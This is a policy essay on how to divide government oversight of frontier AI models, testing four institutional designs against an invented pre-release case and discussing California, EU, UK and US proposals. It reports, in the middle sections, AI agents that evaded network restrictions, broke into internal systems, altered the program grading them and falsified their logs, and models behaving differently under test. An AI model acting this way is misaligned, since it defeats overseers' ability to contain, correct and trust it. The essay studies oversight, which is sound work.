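State laws cover some of the work that federal agencies lack the power to do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office may need help from federal experts to judge these reports. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Most other state legislation deals with narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions, according to Duball.

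The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 divides oversight between the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most of the products and services built with AI. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Oversight is harder when a product is built on another company's model, because a national authority may find harm in the product that was caused by the model. The authority can then ask the AI Office to obtain the information it needs. If one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office can supervise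 both. The act formally assigns responsibility for most problems, but a national authority still has to recognise that the fault lies in the model and ask for help.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests frontier models before and after release. It is not a regulator and cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Its budget appears to be about $80 million a year, based on the Associated Press comparison with CAISI. Because the institute does not answer to the US president, it could check American tests independently, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did with American claims about Iraq. That depends on American companies continuing to give it their models, and Conner could not say whether the unpublished US framework allows them to.

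## Four ways to divide AI oversight, tested on one case

Intelligence agencies mostly look for people who are hiding, whereas AI overseers already know the few companies they need to watch. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that this makes frontier development fairly easy for the law to track, even without a large increase in government capacity. Some lessons from the intelligence agencies are therefore less useful for AI oversight, and others matter more.

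### How far the comparison holds

Overseers who know where to look have less need for institutions like the fusion centers. They can learn more from bank supervision, because a developer, like a bank, can prepare for its overseers. Intelligence agencies are still needed because the people who might misuse a model do hide.

The companies also supply much of the evidence about their own models. Three agencies that read the same company's test report are much like the intelligence agencies that all relied on Curveball's reports about Iraq. A second overseer therefore needs its own evidence even more than a second intelligence agency does. It could run its own tests or collect reports from customers.

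Unlike a bank, which cannot refuse an examination, a US developer can refuse a review. This weakens the banking evidence in favour of a second examiner, because a company that finds one reviewer too strict may stop sending it models. Even if no company does this, reviewers know that one could, and may soften their findings to keep their access.

AI overseers also have much less time. The FBI's Washington office took about 140 days to finish four hours of work on Nidal Hasan, and it still finished more than five months before the shooting at Fort Hood. The federal review of a frontier model lasts 30 days at most. Warnings about AI therefore need an owner and a deadline even more than warnings about terrorism do. Remedies that depend on a later inquiry are less useful because a company cannot take back a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make the model work.

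Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI did not have to ask another organisation for the evidence, so putting all the information in one place does not guarantee that anybody will understand it in time. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) had the same problem before the attempted bombing over Detroit.

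AI experts are probably even scarcer than terrorism analysts were in 2004. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. The small number of frontier models limits the work, but the shortage of experts is still a good reason to have a few teams with different methods instead of many teams running similar tests.

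Common-mode failure is a greater danger for AI than it was for the Iraq estimate. Two analysts may interpret the same report differently, but two agencies that run the same automated test on the same model should get nearly the same result, including the same errors, as the identical computers on Ariane 5 did.

Finally, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. In the OpenAI incident, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A bank may tidy its accounts before examiners arrive, but its loans do not change when they are examined. Bunn's nuclear guards, who know when they are in an exercise, are a closer comparison. If a model behaves well whenever it is tested, adding testers will achieve little. Pooling records then becomes more valuable, because incident reports from ordinary use may reveal behaviour that no test did. Gardhouse and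 colleagues similarly think occasional monitoring is not enough for regulators to oversee AI agents effectively.

### An invented case

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in 21 days, and four organisations each know something relevant.

| Organisation | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The company | In its own test, the model gave a novice useful help towards making a biological weapon | Whether anyone is looking for such help |
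| The government's testing centre | In its test, the model gave no such help | Why the company's result was different |
| An intelligence agency | A violent group has been trying to get this kind of help from AI | Which models could provide it |
| A state office | Users got past the safeguards on the company's previous model | That the new model has the same safeguards |

All of this is true. The tests disagree because the company switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, while the testing centre left them on. The right response is to delay the release, repair the safeguards and test them again, but nobody could work this out from one row of the table. As with Iraq's aluminium tubes, asking how each side did its work could settle the technical dispute.

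An official who does not know why the tests disagree should still not assume that the results cancel out. Suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 such models are dangerous. The company's test catches 80 percent of those and the government's catches 60 percent, while each wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models. The company's test would then flag 800 dangerous models and 450 harmless ones. If the two tests' errors are independent, the government's test would clear 320 of those dangerous models and about 428 of the harmless ones. A model that the company's test flags and the government's clears therefore has a 320 in 748, or 43 percent, chance of being dangerous. That is less than the 64 percent implied by the company's test alone, but more than four times the original 10 percent.

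The warning in this case is right, so the case favours designs that act on warnings. A fair comparison also needs a false-alarm version, in which the company's test was faulty, the model is harmless and a delay would only waste time and money.

| Design | Who sees all four pieces | Who must act | What happens if nobody decides in 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single regulator | The regulator, if the others have to report to it | The regulator | The model stays unreleased |
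| A coordinator without binding powers | The coordinator, if the others choose to share | Only the company | The company can release the model |
| Equal agencies with overlapping duties | Perhaps nobody | Every agency, so perhaps none | The company can release the model |
| Independent testers and one owner | The owner | The owner, by day 14 | The law has to say |

### A single regulator

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something close to a single regulator in September 2026. Their bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and a new board to give it scientific and technical advice. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced model and get its final approval before releasing one to the public. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence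 Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, says it would also pause advanced AI development until the regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

In the invented case, the department would see its own test result and, if the company was honest, the company's. The model would stay unreleased until the department made a decision. This is the design's greatest strength, because an official who is busy or waiting for somebody else cannot let a dangerous model out by doing nothing. In the Detroit and Fort Hood cases, officials' inaction left the attacker free to go ahead.

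The department would not automatically learn about the violent group or the incident report. The intelligence agency might want to protect its source, and the state office might not realise that an old report mattered to a new model. Congress could fix this by requiring both to share such information with the department.

It would be harder to make the department doubt its own test, because its testers found nothing and their colleagues would decide whose result to believe. The CIA was in a similar position in 2002, when it refused to seek the rocket specifications that might have proved it wrong about Iraq's tubes. FBI headquarters also had sole authority over the Moussaoui search, and nobody outside the bureau reopened the question before the attacks.

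The bill's ban on models with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design biological weapons, creates another problem. If the department believed the company, it might have to ban the model when repairing the safeguards would have been enough. A company that expects a ban has a reason not to look for the ability, or to test only with the safeguards on. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. That might make companies follow the rules more carefully, but it might also make them warier of what they write down.

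The best argument for a single regulator is that everyone knows who has to decide. Companies cannot turn to a more lenient agency, and the government can put its few experts in one place. Casar also argues that relying on voluntary commitments, which companies base on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry."

But if companies capture the only regulator, no other body can make up for it. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became an advocate for the programmes it oversaw. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a more recent example, the Boeing 737 MAX. US regulators let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI department that depended on companies for expertise could also be captured.

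Rasser, who wants Congress to create an AI security review agency, replies that the government is open to capture without such an agency, since a competitor's untested claim apparently led to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. This is a good argument for a proper institution, but it does not show that a single agency is enough. Rasser's own plan includes safeguards against capture and a path towards the United States and its allies recognising each other's reviews. Allied testers might then notice problems the American agency had missed.

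In the false-alarm version, the department would probably hold the harmless model for too long, because the public is more likely to blame a regulator for a disaster than for a delay. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act but wanted a more measured approach. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

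### A coordinator without binding powers

A coordinator such as the White House's Super Intelligence Force could bring the four organisations together within a day or two. If its leader was also the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), as Jay Clayton is, it would have a good chance of hearing about the violent group. It could then ask the company why the two tests gave different results and whether the new model used the old safeguards.

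But nobody would have to answer, and only the company could delay the release. The coordinator might also never think to ask the state office. Even if it did, officials there might lack the security clearances to hear why their report mattered, a common problem at fusion centers.

The history of the DNI's office suggests that the result would depend on whether the president supported the coordinator. McConnell had that support as DNI, but Blair did not. A company that knew the president wanted a quick release would have little reason to listen to a coordinator who asked it to wait.

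Still, this design is easier to defend than its weak powers suggest. In the invented case, the company found the danger itself, so it may be willing to delay if someone explains what the other organisations know. Companies may also tell a coordinator more if it cannot punish them. The design needs no new law, and informal cooperation worked well in December 1999, when US agencies shared information freely during the millennium terrorism alert.

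A company's willingness to wait may depend on its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company can slow its own work but not its competitors'. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the company might lose customers by waiting without making the public much safer. The coordinator could ask the rival to wait too, but it would have no more power over the rival than over the first company.

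Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a modest first step, which is for each company to publish who inside it can stop a release and who outside it checks the decision. The company would have to give a named person, a date, a measurable number, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested (or admit that nobody has). In the invented case, the coordinator would at least know whom to call. A company could do this without waiting for its competitors or Congress, but publishing a name would not ensure that the person used the power to stop a release.

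Congress could also strengthen the testing centre a coordinator would rely on. In June 2026 a House Science Committee panel advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A broader draft, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, would also formally establish the centre within the Commerce Department. Putting the centre into law would give its staff some protection, but not much against a later director who wanted to shrink it, as Gabbard did with the proliferation centre.

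In the false-alarm version, a weak coordinator would do little harm because the company could ignore it, unless the coordinator had an impatient president behind it. Officials without power designed for the purpose may use whatever power they have, as they did in June when they turned to export rules.

### Equal agencies with overlapping duties

Now suppose the testing centre, the intelligence agency and the state office all have a duty to protect the public from dangerous models, and none outranks the others. The company sends its test result to all three.

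The testing centre replies that its own test found nothing. The intelligence agency writes a secret report about the violent group and assumes that the testing centre will work out which models matter. The state office assumes that two federal agencies are already dealing with the new model, so it does not send them its report about the old one. Each has acted reasonably, and the company releases the model on day 21.

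Two FBI offices made the same kind of mistake over Hasan, and so did the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office before 6 January 2021.

Europe has a milder version of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make it harder to tell whether the European Union's AI Office or a national authority should enforce the law, which could delay action. They call the wider problem one of "many hands", because one company may build the model, another may build the agent, and a third may put it to use. Rules that rely on each company telling the next what it knows may still leave nobody responsible for the whole.

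The best argument for giving agencies equal standing is that no single one can suppress the warning. If the testing centre gave in to pressure from the company, the state office could still speak up, just as the Energy and State departments dissented from the CIA's view of the tubes. This protection is stronger if each agency can act alone, as state and federal bank examiners can when they disagree about a rating.

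Congress could therefore let each agency delay a release once, for perhaps ten days, without the others' consent. The incident report might then be enough to stop the release while the agencies shared what they knew. But in the false-alarm version, three agencies acting in turn could delay a harmless model for 30 days, and a company might stop cooperating with all of them to avoid this. An agency might also use its ten days to protect itself from blame rather than to investigate.

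Ball's proposal also has several overseers, but they would be private bodies, licensed by the government, that compete to oversee developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competition between overseers would show which approaches work.

In the invented case, the overseer could refuse to certify the company until it repaired the safeguards. But if each company has only one overseer, the others would not look at the model. Competition among overseers would improve the industry's methods over time but provide no immediate backup. Private overseers that need customers might feel more pressure to be lenient than state bank examiners do. Ball recognises this danger and includes measures against a race to the bottom. The legal protection also needs care,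 because it covers misuse by customers, which is the danger in this case.

### Several testers and one owner with a deadline

The remaining design keeps separate testers but gives one official the duty to decide. In the invented case it might work like this:

1. By day 7, the company and the testing centre each record a result, and how they got it, before seeing the other's.
2. The intelligence agency and the state office send the owner anything relevant. The owner has a security clearance and a duty to ask them.
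3. The owner compares the methods, notices that only one test had the safeguards on, and orders a short new test.
4. By day 14, the owner approves the release, delays it or sets conditions, and gives written reasons.

If the owner misses the deadline, the law could let the release go ahead, keep it on hold or pass the case to somebody else. Letting it go ahead would reward a company for answering slowly, while an indefinite hold would let an official block a harmless model by doing nothing. The best compromise seems to be to keep the model on hold and give a second official a week to decide.

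No US intelligence body since 2004 has combined all these features. The NCTC had the primary role in analysing terrorism but no power over other agencies' operations. The FBI's Guardian system set deadlines, but nobody has shown that it stopped more attacks. The design's parts each seem to have helped separately, which is some reason for optimism but doesn't prove that they would work together.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes moving the review under Executive Order 14409 in this direction. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) now both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would provide a separate technical assessment, but agencies with security clearances would still make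 the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

These research centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff. They do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be better at resisting a company than at contradicting the government. In the invented case, a separate team might well notice that the government had tested the model with its safeguards on. The order covers only hacking abilities, so a danger involving biological weapons would need a wider review.

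### How the FRONTIER Act would handle the case

The closest proposal in Congress to this design is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of, for example, contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

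The largest developers would also have to hire a private verifier that the Commerce Department had licensed. If a verifier concluded that a model posed such a risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. Several testers could therefore feed into one decision, but the four warnings in the invented case would not all reach the secretary reliably:

- **The company's test.** The bill requires a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model. A dangerous ability that turns up in a test is not on the list. The company would have to publish its assessment by the day of release, which could be too late. The verifier might find out earlier, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need one.
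- **The government's test.** The secretary would have to apply any relevant test methods that the department had published before making a final finding. In an emergency, the secretary could act provisionally without doing so.
- **The intelligence.** The only official whom the secretary must consult is the department's own under secretary for AI security. Nothing in the emergency procedure makes an intelligence agency contribute what it knows.
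- **The incident report.** The bill would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting rules on developers. A state attorney general could ask to receive the federal reports instead, so states would keep a view of incidents but lose their separate source.

The secretary could then tailor an order to particular users or uses and describe the repair that would end the danger. Such an order would be much better than the export letter of June 2026. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could get a decision within 30 days of applying for an expedited hearing. Final orders would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed them, and the developer could challenge them in a federal court in Washington.

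These are good protections against a false alarm, but the bill protects much less against a secretary who wrongly does nothing. The 72-hour deadline applies to the verifier, and the secretary has no deadline for responding. Congress would hear about every emergency order within three days, but the bill does not require the secretary to report or explain a refusal. A developer can contest an order, but the bill creates no way for a verifier or a state to contest a decision not to issue one.

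The bill also makes the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is sensible insofar as it would prevent officials from using unrelated laws, as they did in June. But the secretary would be both responsible for handling these emergencies and the only official able to act on them, in a department that also promotes businesses, as the FAA did before 2001.

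### When the owner is wrong

An owner can meet every deadline and still make the wrong decision, and others may then rely on it, as they did after the FBI closed its inquiry into Tamerlan Tsarnaev. In the invented case, an owner might trust the government's test because it came from the government and approve the release on day 14, and the other three organisations might then stop worrying.

Published dissent would make this harder. The testing centre, the verifier and the other agencies could each state publicly whether they agreed with the owner, leaving out secret details. But the Energy Department's recorded dissent about Iraq's aluminium tubes changed nothing because nobody had to answer it, so an owner should have to reply to each dissent in writing before the release.

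A company could also appeal a delay, and a tester could appeal an approval. To prevent endless appeals, the bill lets the secretary quickly reject a repeated application that offers nothing new, and the same rule could apply to testers.

A stronger remedy is a second body that can reopen a case. Suppose the owner wrongly approves 20 percent of dangerous models and the second body catches 40 percent of those mistakes, so that only 12 percent get through. If the owner became less careful because somebody else was checking, and began wrongly approving more than a third of dangerous models, more would get through than with the original owner alone. Sagan described this shirking problem among nuclear guards. Limiting the second body to cases with a written dissent or new evidence would reduce the temptation to shirk, because the owner could not count on a review.

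The second body and the owner would need to answer to different people. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA's rule that a team checking safety-critical software must have separate technical staff, managers and money. They suggest paying company supervisors from a fund to which all the companies contribute, so that no company pays its own supervisor. They would also allow a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in these proposals. The paper's authors acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not prove their measures would work.

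Their most useful suggestion may be to record and review decisions not to act. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never its strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A regulator has to defend itself immediately when it stops a product, but may never have to explain why it waited. Reviewers should judge a decision to wait by what the official knew at the time. If they look only at the outcome, officials will choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon might turn away the sickest patients to keep his death rate low.
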